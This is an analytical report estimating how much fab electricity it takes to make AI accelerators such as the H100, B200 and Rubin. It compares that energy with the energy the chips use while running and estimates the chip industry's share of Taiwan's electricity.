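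Spares can raise the yield considerably. Suppose the blocks cover 60% of the H100's die and the spares make up for every defect there. Only the other 40% then has to be free of defects, and Murphy's model gives a yield of 73% at the 2020 defect density and 85% at half that density. The 60% is a guess, and some defects will be too severe to work around, but for a product NVIDIA has sold for years, a yield of about 70% is more likely than 46.4%.

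Raising the yield from 46.4% to 70% lowers the H100's total from 201 to 175 kWh. The saving is limited because yield affects only the processor's share. Electricity use per processor wafer has a bigger effect. If it is 3,500 kWh, the top of the range for a leading-edge wafer, the total rises by 56 kWh.

Electricity per memory wafer is the most important input and the least certain. De Vries used a figure for processors, citing research that electricity makes up the same share of the energy needed to make different types of chip at a similar node. That doesn't show that the amount of electricity is the same, because a memory wafer could take half as much energy of every kind as a processor wafer and electricity's share would not change. Raising the figure from 1,036 to 1,800 kWh, the top of the range for memory wafers, adds 91 kWh to the estimate for an H100.

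Memory yields are uncertain too. TweakTown reported a 2024 estimate by the market-research firm TrendForce that HBM yields, including the vertical connections, were 20 to 30% lower than those of DDR5, the ordinary memory used in servers. According to the appendix, Samsung had fallen behind because of disappointing HBM yields. SK hynix's 80% yield may therefore be higher than the industry average.

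Packaging yield depends on how many parts go into the package. Watson and colleagues assume that 99% of attachments succeed, both when dies go into a stack and when the stacks and processors go onto the silicon slab below them. One failure ruins everything already assembled, so the yields multiply. An H100 has six parts to attach, a processor and five stacks, so its yield is 0.99⁶, or 94%. A B200 has ten, so its yield is 90%, which matches the yield implied by de Vries's wafer counts.

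The table combines these inputs into three cases. The low case sets every input to the end of its range that gives the lowest electricity use, and the high case uses the other end.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| kWh per processor wafer | 2,000 | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| Processor yield | 85% | 70% | 46.4% |
| kWh per memory wafer | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Memory yield, including stacking | 90% | 80% | 65% |
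| Packaging yield | 99% overall | 99% per part | 98% per part |
| **kWh per H100** | **150** | **250** | **440** |
| **kWh per B200** | **250** | **450** | **840** |

In the central case for the H100, the processor takes 2,800 ÷ (57 × 0.70) = 70 kWh. The 45 dies in the stacks take 45 × 1,400 ÷ (476 × 0.80) = 165 kWh. Dividing the two figures' sum by 0.94 gives 250 kWh.

The high values are outer limits, since the inputs are unlikely to all be unfavourable at once. *CarbonClarity* (2025) models the combined uncertainty in fab energy, yield, process gases and the local grid. Its 95th percentile for a 28 nm chip is 1.92 kg of CO2 per cm², 63% above the average. The high case for an H100 is 78% above the central one.

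In both versions of the estimate, making a B200 takes less electricity per unit of computing than making an H100. NVIDIA puts the throughput of a B200 board at 2.3 times that of an H100 board for 16-bit arithmetic, while making each accelerator takes 1.8 times as much electricity in the central case and 1.9 times as much in de Vries's figures. But a fab's load still depends on how many accelerators it makes dies for, and each B200 needs much more silicon than an H100.

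### Does memory really take more than the processor?

In the central case, memory and base dies account for 70% of the electricity used to make an H100 and 65% of that used to make a B200. Carbon studies mostly show a similar pattern. Watson and colleagues attribute 53.2% of their package's emissions to memory dies and 28% to logic dies, a group that includes the base dies. Memory is also well ahead in NVIDIA's figures.

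TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, found the opposite for Blackwell: processor dies caused more than half of the chips' emissions. For Intel's Gaudi accelerator, which has two processor dies and similar memory, it estimated that memory caused nearly 60%. TechInsights attributes the difference to the lower memory yield it assumed for Gaudi. It also left out losses in stacking, which understates memory's emissions in both results.

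Ordinary changes to the inputs are enough to explain the disagreement, because they can reverse whether the processors or the memory take more electricity. If a B200's processor wafers take 2,800 kWh each at a 46.4% yield, and its memory wafers take only 1,000 kWh each at an 80% yield, the two processor dies take 212 kWh and the memory stacks 189 kWh. The processors then account for 53% of the combined total. TechInsights used Murphy's model for its yields, and may have counted too many processor dies as scrap if it made no allowance for spare blocks.

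Memory therefore probably takes the larger share. In the central case, its share falls from the H100 to the B200 because the B200 has twice as many processor dies but only 1.6 times as many dies in its memory stacks. The share rises again in NVIDIA's later products, which keep two processor dies and add memory. TechInsights' *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) describes HBM as fast becoming the dominant source of embodied carbon in advanced AI hardware, often ahead of the processor.

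### Checking against carbon footprints

NVIDIA's carbon footprints for its eight-GPU baseboards are a partial check. They exclude the rest of the server and the product's use and disposal. The table divides each footprint by eight to give a figure per GPU.

| kg CO2e per GPU | H100 board | B200 board |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68 | 140 |
| Processors and other chips | 42 | 80 |
| Cooling parts | 29 | 33 |
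| Assembly | 14 | 16 |
| Everything else | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 164 | 284 |

The B200 column adds up to 283 because of rounding. The second row includes the chips that link the GPUs, so its figures are a little too high for the processors alone.

TechInsights estimates that electricity accounts for 59% of the carbon from making Blackwell's chips, the supply chain for about 30%, and the fabs' own sites for 12%. Applying the 59% to NVIDIA's figure of 110 kg for an H100's chips gives 65 kg from electricity. The grids of Taiwan and South Korea emitted 0.494 and 0.431 kg per kWh in 2023, according to Greenpeace, or about 0.46 kg on average for this mix of chips. At that rate, an H100's chips take about 140 kWh to make. The same calculation gives 280 kWh for a B200.

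TechInsights' estimates imply a higher figure. The company expects emissions from making the average AI GPU to exceed a tonne of CO2e by 2029, nearly seven times those for an H100, which implies a little under 150 kg for the H100. If that covers the chips alone, as TechInsights' comparison of Blackwell and the MI300X does, the same conversion gives around 190 kWh.

Both results are below the central estimate of 250 kWh, and NVIDIA's is slightly below the low case. Generating the electricity in the central case would emit about 112 kg, which is more than NVIDIA reports for the chips from all sources, so either the central estimate is too high or NVIDIA's footprint is too low.

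There are reasons to doubt the footprint. It relies partly on imec's model of an efficient fab running at full capacity. NVIDIA says that suppliers' data covered more than 92% of the board by weight, but most of the carbon comes from chips that make up very little of its 24 kg. NVIDIA's list of components with supplier data doesn't include memory. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether it gave suppliers credit for clean electricity they had bought, which would lower the carbon figure but not the electricity figure.

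Carbon figures for memory also vary too much to settle the matter. NVIDIA's total works out to 0.85 kg per gigabyte for the H100. Li and colleagues use 0.28 kg for an older kind of HBM and 0.24 kg for HBM3E, while Morand and colleagues estimate about 1.8 kg. TechInsights has also revised its model substantially. *AI GPU Growth Directly Impacts Carbon Emission Growth through 2030* put emissions from making AI GPUs in 2024 at 1.21 million tonnes, and the company's later forecast for the same year was 1.8 million.

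Together, the carbon figures suggest that 250 kWh is more likely too high than too low for the dies it covers. It is still a sensible central value for judging whether fabs could run short of power, because an overestimate makes a shortage look more likely.

### What the count leaves out

The 250 kWh covers the processor and the HBM, but making a working AI server takes more electricity, some of it in other chip fabs.

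Packaging and testing are the omitted steps closest to chip fabrication. In TechInsights' comparison, assembly and test account for at most 8% of a product's chip emissions. NVIDIA's figure for assembly, which includes putting the boards together, is 14 kg CO2e per H100. If all of those emissions came from Taiwanese electricity, assembly would use about 28 kWh.

Neither de Vries's count nor the central estimate includes the interposer, the slab of silicon that joins the processor to its memory. It has only a few layers of wiring. Assuming five mask layers, an interposer wafer would take about 170 kWh at TSMC's average of 34.7 kWh per layer. Greenpeace's figure of nine H100s per packaging wafer gives 19 kWh each. Nine may be too low, because the analysts' figures in the same appendix imply about 14 of the larger Blackwell packages per wafer. At 14 per wafer, each interposer would take 12 kWh.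 Even 19 kWh is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for memory.

The rest of the server matters more. Each group of GPUs needs a host, which has CPUs, ordinary memory and storage. Li and colleagues found that hosts account for over half of the embodied carbon in AI inference systems, mainly because of memory, storage and the main circuit board. For the French supercomputer Jean Zay, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives 1,400 kg of CO2e for a host with two CPUs and 656 kg for the four H100s attached to it. The host adds 350 kg per GPU, about twice the GPU's own footprint. Storage for the H100 part of the machine adds 541 tonnes, or around 370 kg per GPU.

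Not all of this is fab electricity, since circuit boards, power supplies and steel cases come from other factories. Ordinary memory does come from chip fabs, often from the same companies that make HBM. TrendForce estimates, according to TweakTown, that an HBM die is 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same 24-gigabit (3-gigabyte) capacity. A wafer would then hold about 670 DDR5 dies instead of 476. At 1,400 kWh per wafer and an assumed yield of 95%, each gigabyte of DDR5 would add roughly 0.7 kWh.

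A server with eight GPUs and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory has 256 GB for each GPU. Making that 256 GB would take about 190 kWh, more than making the H100's own HBM takes in the central case. This excludes the host's CPUs and flash storage. Servers vary widely in memory capacity, so the 190 kWh is only an example. But counting only the accelerator could miss nearly half of the fab electricity used to make AI servers, and memory makers would use most of the missed electricity.

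The energy used to produce materials, such as silicon crystals, purified gases and refined metals, is also left out. Most of it is used at other sites, so it adds little to the load that chip fabs put on their local grids.

### A 2026 accelerator

Rubin, which NVIDIA planned to start shipping in the second half of 2026, has two processor dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling. TSMC makes them on N3P, a version of its 3 nm process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. In *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*, Tom's Hardware counted eight stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and one or two small chips for input and output.

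Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4 memory, and TrendForce says HBM4 dies hold 24 or 32 gigabits each. With 24-gigabit dies, Rubin would need 96, or 12 in each of its eight stacks. The eight base dies bring the total to 104, compared with 72 in a B200 and 45 in an H100.

The range for a leading-edge wafer covers both 3 nm and 5 nm, so the same three cases can be used for Rubin. The Rubin estimate assumes that HBM4 dies are the same size as the previous generation's. It leaves out the electricity used in making the input and output chips, but counts two of them as parts that could fail in packaging.

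| kWh per accelerator | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2023) | 150 | 250 | 440 |
| B200 (2024) | 250 | 450 | 840 |
| Rubin (2026) | 330 | 590 | 1,110 |

Memory and base dies account for 73% of Rubin's central estimate, so the processor's exact size hardly matters. A 2025 projection in Wccftech's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed* put each processor die at 728 mm² instead of about 800, which would lower the estimate by around 20 kWh. The assumption of 2,800 kWh per wafer matters a bit more, since the carbon-based estimate of 3,500 kWh for a 3 nm wafer would add about 40 kWh per Rubin.

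Most of the increase since the B200 came before Rubin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU* lists the upgraded version of Blackwell with 288 GB of memory, the same as Rubin. With the same 24-gigabit dies, it needs as many of them as Rubin does. Its central case comes to about 580 kWh, roughly 130 kWh more than the B200's, with no additional processor silicon.

A Rubin rack holds 72 of these GPUs. At 590 kWh each, they take about 42,000 kWh to make, not counting the rack's 36 CPUs and 36 network switches. No official footprint is available for comparison, because NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists published footprints for only two boards.

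Later designs will need still more memory. Russell (2026), in *Carbon in the Age of AI Chips*, expects the average accelerator to have roughly 250 HBM dies by 2030, and Rubin Ultra, the planned larger version of Rubin, to have about a terabyte of HBM. In the central case, making 250 dies takes about 920 kWh before packaging losses, so the memory alone would take more electricity to make than a whole Rubin does now.

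Yield also matters more in taller stacks. Russell says stacking yields must exceed 93% to keep emissions per usable stack from rising sharply. With a yield of 99% per die, Watson and colleagues get a stack yield of only 87.8% for 12 dies on a base die, and 84.3% for 16. Reaching 93% would require a yield per die of about 99.4% for 12 dies and 99.6% for 16.

Larger packages have a similar problem. Watson and colleagues modelled two ways to double the processors and memory in their MI300X-like design. Placing everything side by side on a larger interposer raised emissions by 141%, a larger increase than doubling the silicon alone would suggest, partly because the share of good packages fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. Stacking the extra processors on top of the existing ones, with taller memory stacks, raised emissions by 89%. These figures measure carbon, but a failed package also wastes the electricity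 used to make it, so the electricity needed for a future accelerator will depend on how its makers assemble it as well as on how much silicon it contains.

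## Making a chip compared with running it

An H100 running at its rated power of 700 watts uses as much electricity in about 12 days as fabs consumed in making its dies. Data centres run such chips for years, so running a chip over its life takes roughly a hundred times as much electricity as making it. Running it causes only about ten times the carbon emissions of making it, and on a very clean grid the difference almost disappears.

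### Payback time

Payback time is how long a chip must run at its rated power to use as much electricity as the fabs used to make it:

payback time = kWh to make the chip ÷ rated power in kW

NVIDIA gives a typical power of 5,600 watts for a board with eight H100s, or 700 watts each, and a maximum of 1,000 watts for each B200. If making an H100 takes 201 kWh, as de Vries estimates, the chip uses that much energy in 201 ÷ 0.7 = 287 hours of running, or 12 days. A B200 that takes 388 kWh to make uses that much in 16 days at maximum power. The other cases from the previous section give a wider range.

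| Payback time in days | Low | De Vries | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 26 |
| B200 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 35 |

The B200 takes longer because fabs use 1.9 times as much electricity to make it, while its rated power is only 1.4 times as high. Much of the extra silicon is memory, which adds a lot to the electricity used in manufacturing but less to the power the chip draws when running.

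The term "payback time" comes from solar power, where it means the time a panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. An accelerator doesn't generate energy, so here the term only means the time a chip takes to use as much electricity as was used to make it.

### Five years of real use

Rated power differs from actual consumption because it leaves out the host computer, storage and cooling, which raise the total, and assumes that the chip always runs at full power, which few chips do.

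At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, these errors nearly cancel. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, the operators metered the machine's 1,456 H100s for 273 days in 2025 and scaled the result to a year. The annual totals were 8,512 MWh for computers and storage and 1,787 MWh for cooling and power equipment. Together, that is about 7,070 kWh per GPU, or an average of 807 watts. Users take about 88% of the available GPU-hours.

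*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) uses larger overheads. It multiplies a GPU's measured power by 1.74 for the rest of the servers and IT equipment, then by 1.2 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 that always drew its full 700 watts would then account for about 1,460 watts. Few chips run that hard for years, so this is close to an upper limit.

The table shows the electricity used to make an H100 as a percentage of what it uses in five years.

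| Electricity over five years | Low (150 kWh) | Central (250 kWh) | High (440 kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 alone at 700 W: 30,700 kWh | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| With host, storage and cooling, as at Jean Zay: 35,400 kWh | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Full load with the larger overheads: 64,000 kWh | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If a B200's actual consumption exceeds its rated power by the same proportion as at Jean Zay, it uses about 50,500 kWh in five years. Making the chip takes 0.9% as much energy in the central case and 1.7% in the high case.

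The lower two rows of the table understate the share a little, because they include the electricity that hosts and storage use but not the electricity that fabs used to make them. Each Jean Zay GPU has 128 GB of ordinary memory in its host. At 0.7 kWh per gigabyte, making that memory takes about 90 kWh, which raises the central share from 0.7% to 1.0%.

Flash storage is harder to estimate. The machine has about 5 terabytes of it per GPU, and making it caused 295 kg of emissions per GPU. If half of those emissions came from electricity at 0.45 kg per kWh, flash adds another 330 kWh per GPU and raises the share to 1.9%.

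Light use matters more than any of this. An H100 that runs at full power for a tenth of its five years, and is otherwise switched off, uses about 3,070 kWh. Making it takes 8% as much electricity as running it, or 14% in the high case. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) covers small laboratories, where this can happen because they rarely have staff whose job is to keep the hardware busy. But most of the world's accelerators belong to companies that paid a great deal for them and want them in use.

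### Google's figures for its own chips

The best evidence on carbon comes from Google, which knows both how its suppliers make its TPUs and how much power the chips draw. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* estimates manufacturing emissions by entering Google's own die sizes, yields and waste-gas treatment rates into imec's fab model, and uses supplier data for parts such as heatsinks. For operation, it averages power-supply readings taken every five minutes across Google's fleet over a representative month, then adds 10% for cooling and other data-centre overheads.

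The study assumes that each machine lasts six years. The embodied emissions cover the TPU, its share of the host computer, shipping, and a share of the data-centre building, but not racks, network equipment or separate storage. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the study's figures, show embodied emissions as a share of the lifetime total.

| Per TPU | Embodied (kg CO2e) | Running, location-based (kg) | Running, market-based (kg) | Embodied share, location-based | Embodied share, market-based |
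|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 386 | 3,137 | 1,166 | 11% | 25% |
| v5e | 402 | 3,104 | 1,154 | 11% | 26% |
| v6e | 692 | 5,759 | 2,141 | 11% | 24% |
| v4 | 693 | 6,187 | 2,301 | 10% | 23% |
| v5p | 1,101 | 11,532 | 4,288 | 9% | 20% |

Power and embodied emissions have risen together, so the location-based share barely changes across the five chips, even though the newest versatile model, the v6e, has nearly seven times the peak speed of the oldest, the v4i.

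In the market-based columns, Google's purchases of clean energy cut the emissions from running by more than half.

A TPU must run for seven to nine months before its operating carbon emissions match its embodied emissions by the location-based method, or 18 to 25 months by the market-based method. Both periods are far longer than the roughly two weeks a chip takes to use as much electricity as the fab used to make it.

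Google has an interest in the answer, but the operating figures are hard to fault because they come from meters. The study found that the rated power of TPUs was two to six times their actual average, so earlier estimates that relied on ratings overstated the electricity used in operation and made manufacturing look less important than it is.

The assumption that electricity stays equally dirty for six years is weaker. If the grids that supply Google's data centres get cleaner, the embodied share of a chip installed today will be higher than in the table.

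### Why a tenth of the carbon is a hundredth of the electricity

The TPU v5p's embodied emissions are 9.5% of its location-based operating emissions. Embodied emissions include sources other than fab electricity, which have to be excluded to estimate the electricity the fab used. The operating emissions of 11,532 kg correspond to about 31,500 kWh at Google's average of 0.366 kg per kWh.

| What the count includes | Making | Running for six years | Ratio |
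|---|---|---|---|
| All embodied emissions | 1,101 kg | 11,532 kg | 9.5% |
| The TPU, without host or building | 585 kg | 11,532 kg | 5.1% |
| Its chips and memory only | 290 kg | 11,532 kg | 2.5% |
| Emissions from the fabs' electricity only | 170 kg | 11,532 kg | 1.5% |
| The same electricity in kWh | 370 kWh | 31,500 kWh | 1.2% |

The first step removes 299 kg for the host and 218 kg for the building. Some of the host's emissions come from memory fabs, so this step removes a little too much.

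The second step removes emissions from shipping, circuit boards, metal parts and cooling. It assumes that chips account for half of the TPU's 585 kg, based on Google's figures for the v5e. In those figures, chips and cooling parts together make up 62% of the accelerator tray's manufacturing emissions. Shipping adds further emissions because Google assumes that its trays cross the Pacific by air. Chips account for a larger share of the emissions from making a bare card. Falk and colleagues attribute 81% of the climate impact of making an A100 to the GPU chip.

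The third step removes emissions from process gases and purchased materials, using TechInsights' estimate that electricity causes 59% of the emissions from making Blackwell's chips. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which examines the development of the Moshi foundation model, reports embodied energy and embodied carbon separately. Embodied carbon is a larger share of total carbon than embodied energy is of total energy, which the study attributes mainly to the fluorinated gases and wet chemicals that fabs use.

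The last step corrects for differences in the grids' carbon emissions. Electricity in Taiwan and South Korea has carbon emissions of about 0.46 kg per kWh, which is a quarter more than Google's average and more than three times that average after counting Google's clean-energy purchases.

The result, 370 kWh, is a rough figure because it combines shares from different products. It is above the central estimate of 250 kWh for an H100, which has slightly less memory than a v5p, but within the range estimated for the H100. At the power Google measured, which includes the host and cooling, a v5p would take about 26 days to use 370 kWh.

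Cleaner power for data centres would widen the gap between the carbon ratio and the electricity ratio. Google's study considers a scenario where 90% of the electricity at each data centre is carbon-free, hour by hour. A v6e's operating emissions would then be about 509 kg over six years, and its 692 kg of embodied emissions would be 58% of the total. The TPU would still use around 15,700 kWh, and the fabs would still have used a few hundred kWh to make it.

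### Studies that put making higher

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attribute a much larger share of the footprint to manufacturing than Google does. Little of the disagreement comes from the footprint of the accelerator itself. A detailed study of an A100 for ADEME changed the carbon estimate by less than 2%, although some other impacts rose by up to a third. The differences come mostly from the electricity that the machines run on and how much other equipment each study includes.

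The French supercomputer Jean Zay is the clearest example of how manufacturing's share of emissions depends on the electricity supply. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* attributes 46% of the yearly emissions from its H100s to manufacturing. The share is this high because French electricity, which is mostly nuclear or renewable, emitted only 21.7 g of CO2e per kWh in 2024. At Google's average of 366 g, electricity for the same machine would emit about 3,770 tonnes a year instead of 224, and the 194 tonnes from manufacturing would be 5% of the total.

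The paper also includes storage, the cooling plant and the power supply system, all of which raise the manufacturing share. But it spreads the emissions from making the computers over ten years, six of heavy use and four of lighter use, which lowers the share. Over six years, manufacturing would account for 52%.

*Green500* (2026) estimates the embodied emissions of Kuma, a cluster with 80 H100 nodes, including its network, storage, administration servers and spare parts. Spread over six years of constant use, these emissions come to 23 g per GPU-hour. The study estimates operating emissions at 40 to 500 g per GPU-hour, depending on the grid, and concludes that embodied emissions are 10 to 60% as large. The lower end should be about 5%, since 23 ÷ 500 is 4.6%.

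These percentages are also easy to misread because some are relative to operating emissions and others to the total. Embodied emissions that are 60% as large as operating emissions make up 37% of the total. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) adds 16% to a GPU's operating emissions for embodied emissions, which is 14% of the total.

Reviews often generalize from such results. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that embodied carbon can exceed operating carbon in busy systems that run on renewable energy, which fits Google's calculation for 90% carbon-free power. *Green AI* (2025) makes the same claim about small deployments with short-lived hardware, which is plausible for carbon when the machines are idle much of the time.

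*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) goes further, saying that the main environmental impact of computing is shifting towards embodied carbon. For AI servers on ordinary grids, Google's measurements suggest the opposite. None of these claims holds for electricity. The fab could use more electricity making an H100 than the chip uses running only if its owner scrapped it after a couple of weeks of full use.

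### Phones and laptops

Morand and colleagues cite research showing that making a user device, rather than running it, causes the vast majority of its lifetime carbon footprint. For servers, they describe production's share as significant.

A rough calculation shows why phones are so different. A phone whose owner fully charges its 15 watt-hour battery every day uses about 5.5 kWh a year. If it has a 1 cm² processor and 8 GB of memory, making the processor takes about 5 kWh and the memory about 6 kWh, assuming an 80% yield and the same wafer figures as for accelerators. The phone takes about two years to use as much electricity as the fabs used for just these two parts, and many owners replace it not long afterwards.

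A laptop with a 2 cm² processor and 16 GB of memory, drawing 15 watts for six hours a day, would take about eight months to use as much energy as it took to make those chips.

Accelerators differ because they use much more power per unit area of silicon. An H100 draws about 11 watts for each square centimetre of silicon in its processor and memory stacks. The phone averages less than 0.2 watts, because it has to run on a battery, stay cool enough to hold, and spend most of the day in sleep mode. Data-centre machines are rarely in sleep mode, and even when idle they use about 60% of their average power, according to research cited in Google's study.

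### What growth does to the ratio

When the number of accelerators is growing, lifetime figures understate the load on fabs, because fabs are making chips for next year's fleet while data centres are still running this year's smaller one.

Suppose that N accelerators are running, each with an average power P, and that their number grows exponentially at a rate g. If owners retire few of them, fabs must make gN new ones a year. Each takes an amount of energy E, so:

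fab power = E × g × N

fleet power = P × N

fab power ÷ fleet power = (E ÷ P) × g = payback time × g

For a fleet that triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 per year. A payback time of 12 days is 0.033 years, so the ratio is 0.033 × 1.1, or 3.6%. Under real operating conditions, with 250 kWh per H100 and Jean Zay's average of 807 watts, the payback time is 13 days and the ratio is 3.9%.

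Retirements raise the ratio, because fabs must also replace the chips that owners remove. If every chip lasts L years, the formula becomes:

fab power ÷ fleet power = payback time × g ÷ (1 − e^(−gL))

| Growth of the fleet | Chips last 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Doubles every year | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Triples every year | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

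Shorter chip lifetimes add little to fab power when the fleet triples every year, because two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old and few need replacing. Even if data centres replaced their accelerators every two years, fab power would rise only from 3.6% to 4.1% of fleet power. The effect would be much larger if the fleet stayed the same size.

The delay between making a chip and switching it on has a larger effect. Production takes up to half a year, and building and installing the servers takes a few more weeks, so fabs use the electricity an average of about 20 weeks before the chip starts work. A fleet that triples every year grows by about half in 20 weeks, so the ratio rises from 3.6% to about 5.5%. With a payback time of 26 days, as in the high case for the H100 and the estimate for the TPU v5p, the ratio reaches 12%.

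De Vries's production figures for Greenpeace provide a check that doesn't use the formula. They imply that chipmakers produced about 1.25 million of the main NVIDIA and AMD accelerators in 2023 and 4.0 million in 2024, and that making the 2024 chips took 984 GWh. If all the 2023 chips and, on average, half of the 2024 ones were running during 2024, at 700 watts each, they used about 20 TWh, so making the 2024 chips took 4.9% as much electricity as running the accelerators that year. Counting older accelerators, host servers and cooling would lower this percentage, while adjusting for the A100s, which draw less than 700 watts, would raise it.

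Growth could be faster still. Verheyden and Eeckhout, in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, use Epoch AI's estimate that the computation used to train leading models grew 4.5-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. If all of that growth came from adding accelerators, with no improvement in the chips, the 12-day ratio would be 4.9% before allowing for the delay. In practice, better chips provide much of the added computation, so the number of accelerators can grow more slowly.

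Solar researchers worked out the same relationship decades ago, when they worried that their industry was using more energy than it supplied. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) explains that a solar industry becomes a net user of energy if it grows faster than 1 ÷ payback time. In the early 1990s, panels took about five years to pay back their energy, which set the limit at 20% a year. Installed capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2015, so the worry was justified until payback times fell. For accelerators with a payback time of 12 days, fab power would match fleet power only if the fleet doubled about every eight days.

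The carbon payback time is much longer, so growth has a far greater effect on yearly emissions reports, in which companies count a machine's embodied emissions in full in the year of purchase. For a fleet of TPU v5ps that triples every year, embodied emissions would be 39% of the location-based total in each yearly report, compared with 9% over the life of each TPU. With market-based accounting, the yearly share would be 63%.

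## How much of Taiwan's electricity chipmaking uses

TSMC used about 9% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025. The whole chip industry, including memory, packaging and server assembly, will use close to 18% in 2026, and Taiwan's state-owned utility expects that share to reach 30% by 2035. Making AI accelerators accounted for a tiny part of the industry's use in 2024 and now accounts for a noticeable part.

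### TSMC's share

The electricity totals in the table cover TSMC's sites worldwide.

| Year | Renewable (TWh) | Other (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.67 | 16.41 | 18.08 | – |
| 2022 | 2.19 | 18.89 | 21.08 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2.59 | 20.63 | 23.22 | 10% |
| 2024 | 3.61 | 21.94 | 25.55 | 10% |
| 2025 | 5.78 | 22.99 | 28.77 | 13% |

The part TSMC uses in Taiwan has to be calculated. Its Taiwanese fabs used 2,940 GWh of renewable electricity in 2025, which was 11.4% of their total:

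2,940 GWh ÷ 0.114 ≈ 25,800 GWh, or 25.8 TWh

TSMC's overseas sites offer a way to check this estimate. By the company's accounting, they run entirely on renewable electricity, and they must have used 2.84 TWh of the 5.78 TWh of renewables it consumed worldwide. Subtracting that from TSMC's worldwide electricity use of 28.77 TWh leaves 25.9 TWh for Taiwan, which is close to the earlier estimate. Averaged over the year, that is a load of about 2.9 GW.

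Taiwan used about 286 TWh of electricity in 2025, which is also a calculated figure. *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%* (2026), a report by the news agency 香港中通社, gives the chip industry's expected use in 2026 as 52 TWh, or 17.71% of Taiwan's electricity, which implies a national total of 294 TWh. Removing one year's growth at 2.5%, the average rate the government forecasts for the next decade, gives 286 TWh for 2025. TSMC's share is then 25.8 ÷ 286, or 9.0%. Any growth rate from 1% to 4% would put the share between 8.9% and 9.1%.

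People often overstate TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity by dividing the company's worldwide use by Taiwan's consumption. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's Power Demand Hits 10% of Taiwan's Supply* (2026), for example, gets 10% by counting all 28.77 TWh that TSMC uses worldwide. The mistake adds only one percentage point because about nine-tenths of TSMC's electricity use is still in Taiwan. The error will matter more as the company's plants in the United States and Japan grow. If a fifth of its use were abroad, the same calculation would overstate its share of Taiwan's electricity by a quarter.

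Another mistake is to divide by the electricity sales of the state-owned Taiwan Power Company (Taipower), which were 239.1 TWh in 2025. Those sales leave out the electricity that factories generate for themselves and the renewable power that companies buy directly from producers. Excluding the renewable power it bought, TSMC used about 22.9 TWh in Taiwan, or 9.6% of Taipower's sales. Dividing TSMC's worldwide use by Taipower's sales combines both mistakes and gives 12%.

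### The rest of the chip industry

TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) attributes the figure of 52 TWh for the whole industry to an internal Taipower assessment. Chip manufacturing uses the most electricity, followed by memory, advanced packaging and server assembly. Server assembly is not usually considered chipmaking, so fabs use somewhat less than 17.7% of Taiwan's electricity.

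TSMC probably accounts for a little over half of the industry's electricity use. If that use is growing by about 10% a year, the total was around 47 TWh in 2025, and TSMC's 25.8 TWh was about 55% of that.

Meter readings support a total of this size. 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年 12月份 EPI電力景氣指數* (2026), a monthly index from the Taiwan Research Institute, reports that chipmakers used more than 30% of the industrial electricity recorded by Taipower's smart meters. Taipower sold about 133 TWh to industry in 2025, so 30% would be 40 TWh. Adding the renewable electricity that TSMC buys for its Taiwanese fabs brings this to 43 TWh. That figure leaves out other chipmakers' renewable purchases and any share above 30%. Differences in definition, such as whether server assembly is included, could explain the remaining gap to 47 TWh.

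### Less electricity nationally, more in the fabs

Taiwan's economy grew by 8.76% in 2025, but its electricity consumption fell by 0.3%, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. Wu Chih-wei, who heads Taiwan's Energy Administration, explained that much of the growth came from makers of chips and electronic components, which earn more per kilowatt-hour than older industries. He added that uncertainty over tariffs reduced production in steel, petrochemicals and other heavy industries, and that frequent typhoons in July and August meant fewer very hot days, so people used less air conditioning.

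Taiwan's electricity use fell by a little under 1 TWh in 2025, while TSMC's use there rose by roughly 2 TWh, from around 24 TWh in 2024. Everyone else in Taiwan therefore used about 3 TWh less than the year before.

The Taiwan Research Institute's index also shows chipmakers' electricity use rising while other customers' use falls. In December 2025 the chip industry used 10.78% more electricity than a year earlier, its fourth month of double-digit growth that year, but Taipower's high-voltage customers as a whole used only 1.59% more. Chipmakers account for about 30% of that total, so the other customers must have used about 2% less. The institute's *2026年 1-2月份 EPI電力景氣指數* (2026) shows the same pattern in January and February, when chipmakers' use was up 8.9% and that of traditional industries fell.

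Taipower's sales have become a poor guide to this growth because companies are switching to renewable power that they buy directly. The institute's *2026年 6月份 EPI電力景氣指數* (2026) reports that Taipower's high-voltage sales were 2.25% lower than in the previous June, while industrial consumption including direct purchases rose 0.58%.

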